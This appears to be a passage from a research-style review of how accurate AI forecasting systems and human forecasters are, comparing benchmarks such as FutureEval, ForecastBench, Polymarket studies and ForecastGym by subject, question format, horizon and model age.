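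Two forecasters beat the market when tested alone, without the correction. Cassi's system was ahead by 0.022 and the superforecasters by 0.017. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because others had singled them out before the analysis. The argument is weaker for Cassi, which the institute singled out for leading the same leaderboard, largely on the same questions.

Ordinary models forecast much better when they are given the market price. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models both with and without it. Converted to Brier scores, their typical result was about 0.235 without the price, hardly better than answering 50% to everything, and about 0.10 with it. Most of their apparent skill therefore came from the price. Copying the price would have scored about 0.085, so their changes to it typically made the forecasts less accurate.

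A record like this can badly mislead a forecaster about its own ability. A forecaster that mostly repeats market prices will look competent in every subject with active markets, and the record will give no sign that it may do worse in subjects without them. To learn how good its own judgment is, it would have to log a forecast before seeing the price.

Forecasters can also use the market price to categorize questions in advance. Dominus grouped questions by how close the price was to 0 or 100% and found that the average forecaster did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%, and worst when it was near 0 or 100%. Between those two groups, the average forecaster's Brier score relative to the market differed by 0.035, or by 0.013 among forecasters that matched or beat the market overall. About half the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. Using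 the market price as the forecast for those questions would have improved the average forecaster's score.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system matched the market, and its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. The superforecasters beat the market. Before the September 2025 cut, for example, they held at 100% while the market stayed in the low 90s and the AI was below 90%. The test covers little more than a dozen events, because the Federal Reserve makes eight scheduled decisions a year. An AI system that relies on the market can't learn much from these outcomes about how well it understands the Federal Reserve.

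### FutureEval's path to near parity

FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by the online forecasting platform Metaculus, compares bots with professional forecasters, called Pros, who answer some of the same questions in the same weeks. The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, 99 of which were also answered by ten Pros. The Pros had three days for each question and could read each other's comments, while each bot had to answer within the last hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

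Metaculus combined the ten best bots into a team, choosing them by their results on the questions that the Pros did not answer. On a yes-or-no question, the team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score on each question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability),

where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros say 80% and the bots 65%, the bots get −21 if the event happens. If it doesn't, they get +56, because they gave 35% to the correct outcome and the Pros gave it only 20%.

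The bot team averaged −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, −8.9 in the fourth, and −17.7 in the first quarter of 2025. Its score fell to −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 (95% interval −28.63 to −11.41) and was −1.25 in spring 2026 (interval −4.87 to 2.37). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a later score of −0.26. Neither 2026 score differs significantly from zero, and the change between them could easily be luck.

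In the second quarter of 2025, the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, in relative terms and on a geometric average. The gap was 1.2% by spring 2026 and 0.3% by summer. The bots' average score rose from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 to −1.25 in spring 2026, an improvement of about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. The bots' forecasts also moved much closer to the Pros', as the intervals imply that the standard deviation of the score on a single question fell from about 42 to about 18.

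The Pros had the better forecast on 64% of the questions in the spring tournament, but many of the bots' wins were larger. A count of wins would therefore have favored the Pros more than the scores did. Nine of the ten individual Pros finished ahead of every bot in spring, and four did so in summer. Adding more bots to the team did not help in summer, when a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

De Neufville (2026), who competes with AI forecasters, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that he now thinks they are close to human performance, though he didn't a year earlier. He works with Preseen, a company that makes such forecasters, so he is not a neutral observer. Good Judgment's July reply still cited the Pros' large lead at Metaculus, but that lead has since disappeared in the 2026 results.

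### Formats, and how fast a weakness can expire

FutureEval has three question formats. A binary question has a yes-or-no answer. A multiple-choice question lists several outcomes, and the forecaster divides 100% probability among them. For a numeric question, such as one about the average price of gasoline in April, the forecaster gives a probability distribution over possible values. Metaculus broke down the bot team's head-to-head scores by format.

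| Format | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 | Questions in spring 2026 | Rough standard error, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | −14.8 | −2.51 | 63 | 2.3 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.02 | 9 | 6 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.47 | 21 | 4 |

The standard errors assume that scores within each format vary as much as scores across all 99 questions. Metaculus gives no interval for the numeric questions because there are few of them and their scores aren't normally distributed. On this rough estimate, none of the three spring scores is clearly different from zero, and the bots' numeric lead is smaller than one standard error.

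Some details of the numeric format may also have helped the bots. A bot submits its distribution through software, while a person has to shape it by clicking on a screen. Some bot makers took advantage of this on questions that allowed only whole-number answers, by submitting distributions with a spike at each whole number. This raises a bot's score even if it has no better idea of which number is right. Metaculus converted such questions to a different type when it discovered them. Its software also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability within the allowed range, which keeps some of the bots' worst forecasts out of their record. This rule need not favor the bots, because the screen also prevents people from making forecasts that bad.

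Multiple choice was the bots' worst format in the first and second quarters of 2025 and in spring 2026. The spring set had only nine such questions, so this is weak evidence of a lasting problem. The scoring may also exaggerate it, because the correct option among four or five often has a modest probability, and a logarithmic score penalizes small differences more when probabilities are low. A bot loses 69 points if it gives the correct option 5% when the Pros gave it 10%, but only 6 points if it gives 85% when they gave 90%.

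Numeric questions went from a clear weakness to a possible strength within a year. A forecaster that decided in mid-2025 to decline all numeric questions, without rechecking, might by spring 2026 have been declining some of the questions it could forecast best. A recalibration rule from 2025 could also have become outdated, correcting an error that newer models no longer made. Scores on multiple-choice questions improved about as much as scores on numeric ones, and binary scores improved by about 12 points, so most of the change seems to have come from better forecasters overall. These scores are for a team whose membership changed, and bot makers could replace the underlying model at any time, so the record under one product name may cover several different forecasters.

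More questions would normally settle whether the numeric lead is real, but they arrive slowly. With the spread seen in spring, a lead of 3.47 reaches two standard errors after about 110 questions. At 21 questions a season and three seasons a year, that takes more than a year and a half, and the first season's bots will be obsolete by then. If a forecaster waits for a conclusive record in each format, most of that record will describe its predecessors. It can use a shorter record if it treats the result as provisional and keeps making unpublished forecasts in the categories it declines, to notice when a weakness has gone.

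### Subjects on Polymarket

The Polymarket study by Li and colleagues has the widest breakdown by subject. It covers 3,000 questions in nine domains, and the six models had no access to search. About half of the questions resolved from mid-2025 on, and the table gives the models' Brier scores on these later questions. It leaves out two domains with only 14 questions each and a residual group that holds half of all the questions.

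| Subject | Questions | Four Claude models, best to worst | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 115 | 0.123–0.166 | 0.171 | 0.210 |
| Cryptocurrency | 178 | 0.164–0.176 | 0.192 | 0.203 |
| Science and technology | 95 | 0.159–0.190 | 0.179 | 0.274 |
| Politics | 64 | 0.165–0.219 | 0.205 | 0.220 |
| Sports | 243 | 0.195–0.208 | 0.216 | 0.229 |
| Geopolitics | 34 | 0.102–0.229 | 0.143 | 0.149 |

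The question counts are slightly lower for one Claude model because some of its answers were unreadable. Scores differed much more between subjects than between versions of Claude. For Claude Opus 4.1, the gap between weather and sports was 0.082, more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. Li and colleagues conclude that no subject suits all language models, because the best and worst subjects differ from model to model. That conclusion is based partly on geopolitics, where the split between two versions of Opus described earlier comes from 34 questions. Sports has seven times as many questions, and all the models have similar, poor scores on it.

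These are raw scores, and the paper reports a base rate for all the questions together but not for each subject, so it is hard to tell which subjects the models forecast well. If 14% of the weather questions resolved yes, a constant forecast of 14% would score 0.12, about the same as the best Claude model. Claude would then have no skill in its best subject beyond knowing that most weather questions resolve no.

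The models also tended to make large errors on the same questions. On questions that resolved after the training cutoffs, the squared errors of two Claude models had an average correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for any two of the six models. Li and colleagues suggest that the models hedge toward similar base rates when they know nothing about an event. Some correlation would appear even among perfect forecasters, since an unlikely event that happens gives a large error to everyone who called it unlikely. Shared errors therefore can't be used to tell whether a subject is unpredictable or the models lack the same knowledge.

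### When news helps and when it hurts

In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) tested whether news improves forecasts on 150 questions from the first seven months of 2025, with 25 in each of six subjects. Four models answered each question twice, first with only the question and its date, then with up to ten news snippets from before that date. The accuracies below are averages across the four models.

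| Subject | Correct without news | Correct with news |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |

News helped all four models in finance and three of the four in sports, but it hurt three in entertainment and three in technology. Karkar and Chopra traced some of the errors to how the models read the news snippets. One model correctly answered no when asked whether US tariffs on China would go above 150% by the end of June, then switched to yes after reading headlines saying that higher tariffs were likely. On another question, about whether applications to a program called MATS would open in March, the model changed its answer to fit search results about the Mid-America Trucking Show.

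Recalibration would not fix these mistakes, because the model was forecasting a different event from the one in the question. Better searching would fix the truck show case. In some other cases, the forecaster could learn from its record by subject to give headlines less weight.

The samples are small, with 25 questions per subject, so a change of 12 percentage points means each model got three more questions right on average. The pattern may also be limited to weaker models. GPT-5, the newest of the four, was at least as accurate with news as without it in all six subjects. A rule such as "don't read the news for entertainment questions" would have helped the other three models, but GPT-5 would have gotten one fewer question right.

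FutureEval offers a rough check on whether search helps. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eleven bots on the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search tools or none. The bot with the AskNews search service scored higher than the one with no research, but their confidence intervals overlapped. A small average benefit could mean that research helps on some questions and misleads the model on others, or that this model makes little use of what it finds.

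Karkar and Chopra's Brier scores are less trustworthy than their accuracy figures. In geopolitics without news, GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the questions correctly, yet its Brier score was 0.40. A model that gives at least 50% to each answer it names can't score worse than 0.34 with 22 right answers and three wrong ones. The models had to give an answer and a "confidence", but Karkar and Chopra scored that number as the probability of yes. The published examples include one no with a confidence of 0.34 and another with 0.85, so the models seem to have sometimes given the probability of yes and sometimes their confidence in the answer. A recalibration rule fitted to this record would be correcting a recording error and might make sound forecasts worse.

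### What models remember about each subject

Knowing a subject's past helps a forecaster estimate base rates, but doesn't guarantee that it can predict the subject's future. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) describe Prophet Arena, a live benchmark built on questions from the prediction market Kalshi. In one experiment, they asked each model whether it recognized each of 100 events from before its training cutoff and what the outcome was.

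The models recalled entertainment events best. In politics and in climate and weather, they recalled few events and often got the outcome wrong. This is partly because of how Kalshi writes its questions. A weather question might be about the highest temperature in Miami on a certain day in 2023, which few texts would mention. Regulation limited Kalshi's election markets at the time. Its politics questions were therefore often about numbers such as President Biden's approval rating on a given date, and a model could fail on these despite extensive knowledge of American politics.

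Models differed in how well they distinguished events they remembered from events they had forgotten. GPT-5's reported recollections in economics and politics were all correct. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash reported recollections in every subject, but almost all of those in politics and weather were false. A forecaster that builds its base rates on memories like these will get them wrong in the subjects where it has the least information. The Prophet Arena study does not settle whether false memories make forecasts worse.

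Models remembered past events in entertainment better than in any other subject in Prophet Arena, but entertainment was also the subject in which news harmed forecasts most in Karkar and Chopra's test. The two studies used different questions, so their results only tentatively suggest that a forecaster shouldn't treat its knowledge of a subject's history as evidence that it can handle current news about it.

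### Which differences hold up

Without search, language models do poorly on sports in both studies that allow the comparison. Sports was the worst reported subject for three of the four Claude models on Polymarket, and models in Karkar and Chopra's test got about half of the sports questions right. Geopolitics was among the better subjects in both studies, though not for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude's good results on weather come from only one study.

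Question difficulty could explain much of this. People like to bet on sports contests whose result is in doubt, so many sports questions are close to 50-50 for any forecaster. About 76% of the events in Prophet Arena are sports events, and the market price had a Brier score of 0.187 on that benchmark, close to GPT-5's 0.184. On ForecastBench's market questions, where half the prices are close to 0 or 100%, the market scored 0.077. The two benchmarks average their scores differently, but a gap this large mostly reflects how uncertain the events were. A model that declined all sports questions would improve its average Brier score in most of these tests without having learned anything about its own forecasting ability.

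Geopolitics may look easy because many questions ask whether something dramatic will happen before a deadline, and usually it doesn't. On Karkar and Chopra's 25 geopolitical questions, three of the four models were right 84% of the time. A forecaster that always answered no would have done as well if 21 of the questions resolved no. Weather questions on Polymarket may look easy for the same reason. Models in Prophet Arena could reproduce almost no reliable information about the weather on particular days, which makes it more likely that good weather scores come from lopsided questions or general knowledge of the climate.

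Li and colleagues name the lack of market prices as a limitation of their study. With a base rate and a market price for each subject, their data could show whether the models are weak at sports or sports is just hard to predict. Without these figures, a forecaster can use these studies only as a list of subjects to check in its own record.

### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens, for example whether unemployment will rise if the central bank cuts interest rates. If the bank doesn't cut rates, the question is void and nobody gets a score. FutureEval's spring tournament had no conditional questions, so the bots' near parity with the Pros there is little evidence of how well they would do on them.

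AI forecasters may do badly on questions that ask for the probability of Y given X when X is unlikely. That probability is P(X and Y) ÷ P(X), and dividing by a small number magnifies errors. Suppose X has a 5% chance and X and Y together have a 2% chance, so the right answer is 40%. A forecaster that gets the chance of X right but puts the joint chance at 3% will answer 60%. An error of one percentage point, which would hardly matter on an ordinary question, becomes an error of 20 points.

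In the simulated strategy game of Lee and colleagues, models that learned one true fact about the future usually moved their probabilities in the right direction but by the wrong amount. This is the closest evidence on conditional questions, because answering them requires the same kind of update, but from a fact that is only assumed.

A forecaster also learns very slowly from conditional questions. If the conditions have a 5% chance of being met, 1,000 questions yield only about 50 outcomes. With the spread assumed in the earlier table, it takes 100 outcomes, and so about 2,000 questions, for a gap of 0.05 in Brier score to reach two standard errors. Users often want to know what effect a condition would have, but even a long record can't show whether the forecaster distinguishes that effect from whatever else would follow. Central banks tend to cut rates when they expect the economy to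 weaken, so unemployment may well rise after a cut that did nothing to cause it. A forecaster could correctly predict that rise while wrongly believing that the cut would cause it.

Conditional questions yield so few outcomes that a forecaster has almost no data for fitting a correction, and a rule learned from its ordinary questions may not apply. Declining to answer is therefore easier to justify for conditional questions than for most formats, at least when the condition is improbable or the user means to act on the answer. When the condition is likely, the conditional probability must be close to the event's unconditional probability, so the forecaster's record on ordinary questions is a better guide.

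### AI progress

Forecasters with excellent records on other subjects have underestimated progress in AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term risks and nearer events. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores them on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. But according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* page, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the advances in AI that later happened, while the experts gave 24.6%.

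These averages do not prove a bias by themselves, because they cover only advances that happened. If a calibrated forecaster gives 10% to each of 100 possible advances, about ten should happen, and its average probability for those ten will be 10%. Measuring the bias also requires the forecasts for advances that didn't happen. The experts' higher average counts in their favor only if their probabilities for those other advances were not equally raised.

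But other cases also suggest that people underestimate how quickly AI forecasters improve. De Neufville, a forecaster himself, changed his mind a year after doubting that language models were the right tool for forecasting at all. In FutureEval's first four comparisons between bots and Pros, up to mid-2025, the bots showed no upward trend and did worst in the last one. Anyone who extended that record would have expected the bots to stay far behind in 2026. An AI forecaster may make the same mistake, since its knowledge of AI stops at its training cutoff.

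An error that is consistently in the same direction is better handled by correcting the forecast than by declining to make one. The experts' higher probabilities also suggest that better information was available in 2022, so the subject was not equally hard for everyone. The size of the correction is hard to choose. Tripling the odds would raise the superforecasters' 9.7% to nearly the experts' 24.6%, but it would also raise 50% to 75% and 80% to 92%. If 50% was the right probability, raising it to 75% adds 0.0625 to the expected Brier score.

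The record also provides less evidence than the number of questions suggests, because faster progress than expected pushes many AI questions toward yes at once. By the formula for related questions given earlier, 20 questions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only about two independent ones. Once people notice that a benchmark is rising quickly, question writers will also ask about higher scores, so a rule that raises every probability may raise them too far.

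A more careful correction would change the forecaster's estimate of the pace of AI progress. If AI systems have been reaching milestones in two-thirds of the time the forecaster expected, it can shorten its estimates for the next milestones and recalculate the probabilities. This raises the chance of a milestone that was expected just after the deadline and hardly affects one that was expected decades later. Because the evidence amounts to a few independent observations, the forecaster should shorten its estimates by less than a third and revise them as new results arrive. Declining to forecast makes more sense for questions about abilities that no system has yet shown any sign of, because there is no pace to correct.

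## How accuracy changes with horizon and with the age of the model

Two lengths of time matter for a language model's forecast. The horizon runs from the forecast to the event, and the age of the model's knowledge runs from its training cutoff to the event. Suppose a model's training data ends in January, and someone asks it in March about an event in June. The horizon is three months and the age is five. If someone asks again in May, the horizon falls to one month but the age is still five. Most records mix the effects of horizon and age, but repeated forecasts of one event isolate the effect of horizon because the age stays fixed. Forecasts made a month ahead of events in June, July and August isolate the effect of age.

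A model's age is measured from its training cutoff, which is uncertain. GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023, but when Paleka and colleagues told the model that its knowledge ran to November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that month. It may have guessed, since press reports in October had discussed a possible visit.

### The last two weeks before an event

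In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) followed 150 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket and Kalshi for two weeks from September 14, 2026. The questions had starting prices between 10% and 90%. Every two days, the researchers searched for information on each open question with four commercial search services and stored the results. Once the outcomes were known, they gave the stored results to four language models in chronological order, and the models made a new forecast at each step without seeing the market price. Of the 150 questions, 144 settled in time to be scored.

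The table gives Brier scores at the last step before each event, using results from one search service, Tavily.

| Forecaster | Training cutoff | Without search results | With search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | February 2026 | 0.260 | 0.217 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | 0.300 | 0.218 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | not disclosed | 0.258 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | 0.279 | 0.244 |
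| Market price | | | 0.176 |

Without search results, every model did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. With them, every model still trailed the market.

The models' scores stayed roughly flat as the event approached. The average of their four forecasts scored 0.224 over all steps and 0.219 at the last one. The market improved much more, from 0.199 to 0.176. The models' gap to the market grew from 0.025 to 0.043, so relative to the market they were weakest just before the event, when one might expect forecasting to be easiest. In Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues found that models did improve as events approached, but those models could see market prices, which were also improving.

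Only forecasts of the same questions at different horizons can show how horizon affects accuracy. Every model in ForecastGym scored better on questions that ran for 10 to 14 days than on those that ran for 2 to 5 days, by 0.057 in Gemini's case. But there were only 21 short questions, and they may have been harder. The blogger niplav found a similar pattern in human forecasts on Metaculus and PredictionBook. Questions with a longer life had slightly more accurate predictions on average, though the correlation was close to zero. Yet predictions were generally less accurate the longer before resolution people made them. A forecaster that sorts its record by horizon without checking which questions are in each group could wrongly conclude that its accuracy improves with horizon.

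### Why the models trailed the market

The average of the four models was about as well calibrated as the market but had only about half its discrimination, so recalibration could do little to close the gap. Claude Sonnet 5 is a partial exception, because events it gave about a 5% chance happened 38% of the time. Using the market price alone worked better than any mixture of price and model forecasts that Tao and colleagues tried. Even a mixture of 80% price and 20% models scored 0.179, which was slightly worse.

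The models came within 0.004 of the market on ordinary sports contracts, such as who wins a match. Almost all of the gap between the models and the market came from other subjects, including album sales, review scores and awards. This supports the view that poor raw scores on sports mostly reflect how hard matches are to predict. A forecaster that declined sports questions because of those scores would give up the questions on which it is closest to the market.

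Tao and colleagues examined the 111 steps at which models trailed the market by more than 0.1. They gave Gemini the outcome and had it look for a fact that would have improved the forecast and check whether the models already had it. Public information the models lacked accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as information they misread. Often another search service had returned the missing fact, or no model had searched for it. In other cases, the information was in sales trackers or data dashboards that the searches did not cover. For one album, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week units, while the market put the chance of more than 50,000 at 99%. The actual figure was 61,000.

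Some models did misread evidence. On a question about whether the Panama Canal would have more than 225 transits in a week, all the models read that limits on the canal allowed at most 226. Three of them still gave probabilities between 43% and 60%, when the market probability was 6%.

One model made these diagnoses after the outcomes were known, when it is easier to recognize which facts were decisive. The diagnoses also cover only the worst steps, from 49 questions. But missing information would explain why the models' scores stayed flat while the market's improved. It would also make the record specific to both the model and its search tool. Switching search services changed Gemini's score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 difference between the best and worst of the four models.

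### Notes kept during a question

In the main test, each model carried forward its previous forecast, a short rationale and a set of notes that it rewrote at every step. Tao and colleagues also tested Gemini with other memory setups, averaging its Brier score over all steps. Gemini scored 0.228 with all three and 0.237 with no memory, a small but statistically significant difference. Most of the benefit may come from remembering the last forecast, since Gemini scored 0.232 with its forecast and rationale but no notes, which was not significantly worse than in the main test. It also scored 0.232 when it reread all the earlier search results, which took twice as much input.

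Memory, in the form of notes, mainly made the forecasts steadier. Without notes, the average change between steps was 8.4 percentage points, and forecasts moved in the same direction as the market only half the time. With notes, the average change was 4.5 points, and forecasts moved with the market 59% of the time. But notes can also preserve a mistake. Before a decision by Norway's central bank, all four models kept noting that inflation was softening and lowered their forecasts of a rate rise, while the market's forecast rose and the bank went on to raise rates. These notes concerned a single open question, unlike lessons that an agent carries from resolved questions to new ones.

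### Searches made after the event

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so developers often test forecasters on past events and restrict the search engine to pages from before the forecast date. Tao and colleagues checked this shortcut by rerunning searches for 60 settled questions. A language model judged that, even with a date filter, the results nearly gave away the outcome for 43% of the questions with one search service, 60% with another and 92% with a third. It also flagged 10% of the questions in the original recordings of the searches, partly by mistake and partly because some answers were already public.

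The filters failed because many pages have no date, and others keep their original date after being updated. A preview of a match, for example, may later become a report of the outcome. Gemini scored 0.080 with the leakiest filtered search results and 0.224 with those the original searches had returned for the same questions. A record built this way would mainly show which outcomes are easy to look up. It could also hide any effect of horizon, because a page that gives the outcome helps a forecast dated a year before the event as much as one dated the day before.

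### What happens as a model ages

In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) introduced Daily Oracle, a benchmark that generates questions from each day's news. They tested language models on 31,510 questions about events from January 2020 to December 2024. Over that period, average accuracy fell from 65% to 51% on true-or-false questions and from 58% to 52% on multiple-choice questions.

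Many of these events happened before the models' training cutoffs, so the decline combines weaker recall of more recent news with worse forecasting. GPT-4, which has an April 2023 cutoff, correctly answered 67% of multiple-choice questions about 2022 but only 52% of those about 2024. On true-or-false questions, though, its accuracy fell faster before the cutoff than after it. Giving models recent articles raised their accuracy but did not stop the decline. Most models did somewhat worse on later questions even when they had the article containing the answer. Dai and colleagues attribute this to outdated representations of language and the world.

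Part of the decline in accuracy comes from refusals to answer, which Dai and colleagues counted as errors. One model, Mixtral, refused 14% to 28% of questions when it had no articles. Its accuracy on true-or-false questions about 2024 was 36%, well below chance, because of its refusals.

The questions are also doubtful. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could get more than 80% of the true-or-false questions right by exploiting shortcuts in how they were written. They estimate that over 90% of the questions are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, such as whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Daily Oracle is therefore reasonable evidence that outdated knowledge makes forecasts worse, but poor evidence of how quickly forecasting ability declines.

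Newer results do not show how fast accuracy declines either. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that accuracy and Brier scores gradually worsened from month to month on questions about May to August 2025, but each month had different questions, which may also have varied in difficulty. In ForecastGym, Gemini had the worst score of the four models without search results, even though its disclosed cutoff was the most recent.

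*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) shows that a fixed model's scores can rise or fall over time. Two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse on more recent material in a test of predicting scientific citations, but better in a test about the news. Across 19 other models and 12 datasets, the latest year's score predicted the next year's with about a third less error than the average of all earlier years. With monthly scores, using the latest month alone cut the error by about a fifth. Methods that model the whole series did better still, including exponential smoothing, which gives older results progressively less weight.

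None of the 12 datasets consists of forecasting questions, and most of the material predates the models' cutoffs. If the pattern carries over to forecasting, a forecaster should give recent outcomes more weight but still use older ones, because a category with ten resolved questions a month has too few in any one month to support a correction.

### Horizons of years

Old long-range predictions are hard to score. For example, Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* cites a 1975 prediction that a satellite system would relay data "at gigabit rates" by 2000. The prediction doesn't include a probability, so it has no Brier score.

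Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) had better data in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. In 1988 and 1997, they asked specialists and other well-informed people for the probability that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, they also asked about changes to national borders. The table compares the forecasters' Brier scores with the scores from always forecasting the base rate.

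| Years ahead | Nuclear: forecasters | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: forecasters | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Raw scores get worse at longer horizons, partly because more happens in 25 years than in five. About 10% of the borders changed within five years and 23% within 25. The forecasters still beat the base rate at 25 years, even though Tetlock and colleagues calculated it from the actual outcomes, which nobody could have known in advance. Nuclear specialists scored better than the others, with 0.05 against 0.08 at 25 years, but border specialists had no advantage. How far ahead forecasters can usefully predict seems to depend on the subject.

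The evidence is thin because only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance of being accurate.

There is hardly any comparable evidence for language models. ForecastBench (2025) collects forecasts for three, five and ten years ahead, but its first forecasts date from July 2024, so none of these can be checked before July 2027. Testing today's models on the questions from 1988 and 1997 would not help, because their training data covers the outcomes.

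One check needs no outcomes. If an event has the same chance f of happening in each period, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

If the risk of an event is constant, a 20% chance within five years implies 36% within ten and 67% within 25. Tetlock and colleagues found that people who gave 10% or more for the first five years usually raised their forecasts for longer periods by less than a constant risk implies. A model can check its own forecasts in the same way, though a mismatch is an error only if the risk really is constant.

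### Why a young record misleads

Questions with short horizons resolve first, so a young record contains few long-horizon ones. The long-horizon questions that have resolved are also a biased sample, because a question about whether an event will happen by 2030 can resolve early only if the event happens.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 40% chance of happening within five years. Forty of them happen, eight each year, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives each event an 80% chance.

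| Time since forecast | Resolved yes | Resolved no | Still open | Brier score for 40% | Brier score for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 | 0 | 92 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 4 years | 32 | 0 | 68 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 5 years | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

Every question that resolves before the fifth year resolves yes, so for four years the overconfident forecaster looks excellent, while the calibrated one looks worse than someone who answers 50% to everything. A recalibration rule fitted to the resolved questions would change 40% forecasts to 100%, which would score 0.60 on the full set. Collecting more outcomes before the fifth year does not correct the rule, because they are all yes too.

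Pooling horizons makes the problem harder to see. If the calibrated forecaster also answered 100 one-year questions at 40%, and 40 came true, its record after a year would show 48 yeses in 108 resolved questions, or 44%. The forecaster would look well calibrated at every horizon, although the record contains almost no data on the long horizon.

A question's wording can reverse the bias. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, which could resolve early only as no. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another had resolved early in a way that gave away the answer. The same selection can affect any sample of settled markets, such as Li and colleagues' 3,000 questions, because a market with a distant deadline can be included only if it settled early.

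A forecaster can avoid the bias by waiting until each question's original deadline to score it, even if the question resolved sooner. In the example, that means waiting five years. Forecasting intermediate dates as well provides some evidence earlier. If the risk is constant, a 40% chance over five years implies about 10% in the first year, and an 80% chance implies about 27%. A question about the first year resolves by the end of that year, whether or not the event happens. If eight of 100 events happened in the first year, that would be consistent with the calibrated forecaster's 10% and strong evidence against the other forecaster's 27%, provided the events were mostly independent. The check cannot show whether a forecaster is right about the later years, when the risk may change.

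## What feedback has taught human forecasters

Psychologists have studied for decades how people learn from records of their own judgments. Many of their experiments used questions about general knowledge instead of future events, but several measured calibration and discrimination separately, so their results show what kind of feedback improves each.

### Forecasters who find out the next day

Forecasters at the US National Weather Service have given the public a probability of rain since 1965, and they soon find out whether it rained. The meteorologist Allan Murphy (not the author of the agent study described earlier) and Robert Winkler tested whether they could do the same for temperature, which official forecasts gave without probabilities. Their paper *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (1973) describes work with four Denver forecasters with an average of 26 years'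 experience. Two of them gave temperature ranges they thought had a 50% and a 75% chance of containing the day's high or low. Over 132 forecasts, the temperature fell inside the 50% range 45% of the time and inside the 75% range 73% of the time. Both gaps are within about one standard error.

The other two forecasters used a different format, giving the probability that the temperature would fall in a range 5 or 9 degrees wide. *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) reports that these probabilities were on average considerably too high. The format may have caused the overconfidence, but only two people used each format, so the cause may instead have been a difference between the people.

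The Denver experiment didn't vary the feedback, so it can't show that feedback made the forecasters good, but comparisons between professions suggest that it did. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, review earlier research and list meteorologists, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players as groups with excellent calibration and timely feedback. They list corporate executives predicting markets, doctors making diagnoses, and geopolitical forecasters as groups that tend to be overconfident. For geopolitical forecasters, they cite Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, which found that political experts were more confident than their record justified. Slow feedback may not fully explain this overconfidence, because politics may also be harder to predict than rain.

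### How much people learn from a report on their calibration

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people answer 200 questions in each of 11 sessions. After every session, the trainees got a graph of their calibration and several scores, and discussed them with an experimenter for five to ten minutes. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern.

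Sampling error may explain why the first report produced most of the improvement. With 200 answers, the standard error of a person's overall overconfidence is about 3 percentage points, so someone who is overconfident by 10 points can see it clearly. If the same 200 answers cover twenty subjects equally, the standard error for each subject is about 15 points, so one session is not enough for that person to learn that they are overconfident about geography, for example.

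Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, compared several kinds of feedback on forecasts of football games. Their subjects made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Those who got a report on their calibration became better calibrated, and the improvement again came in a single step, between the second and third sessions. Learning only the outcomes had very little effect, and a report on discrimination did not help much more.

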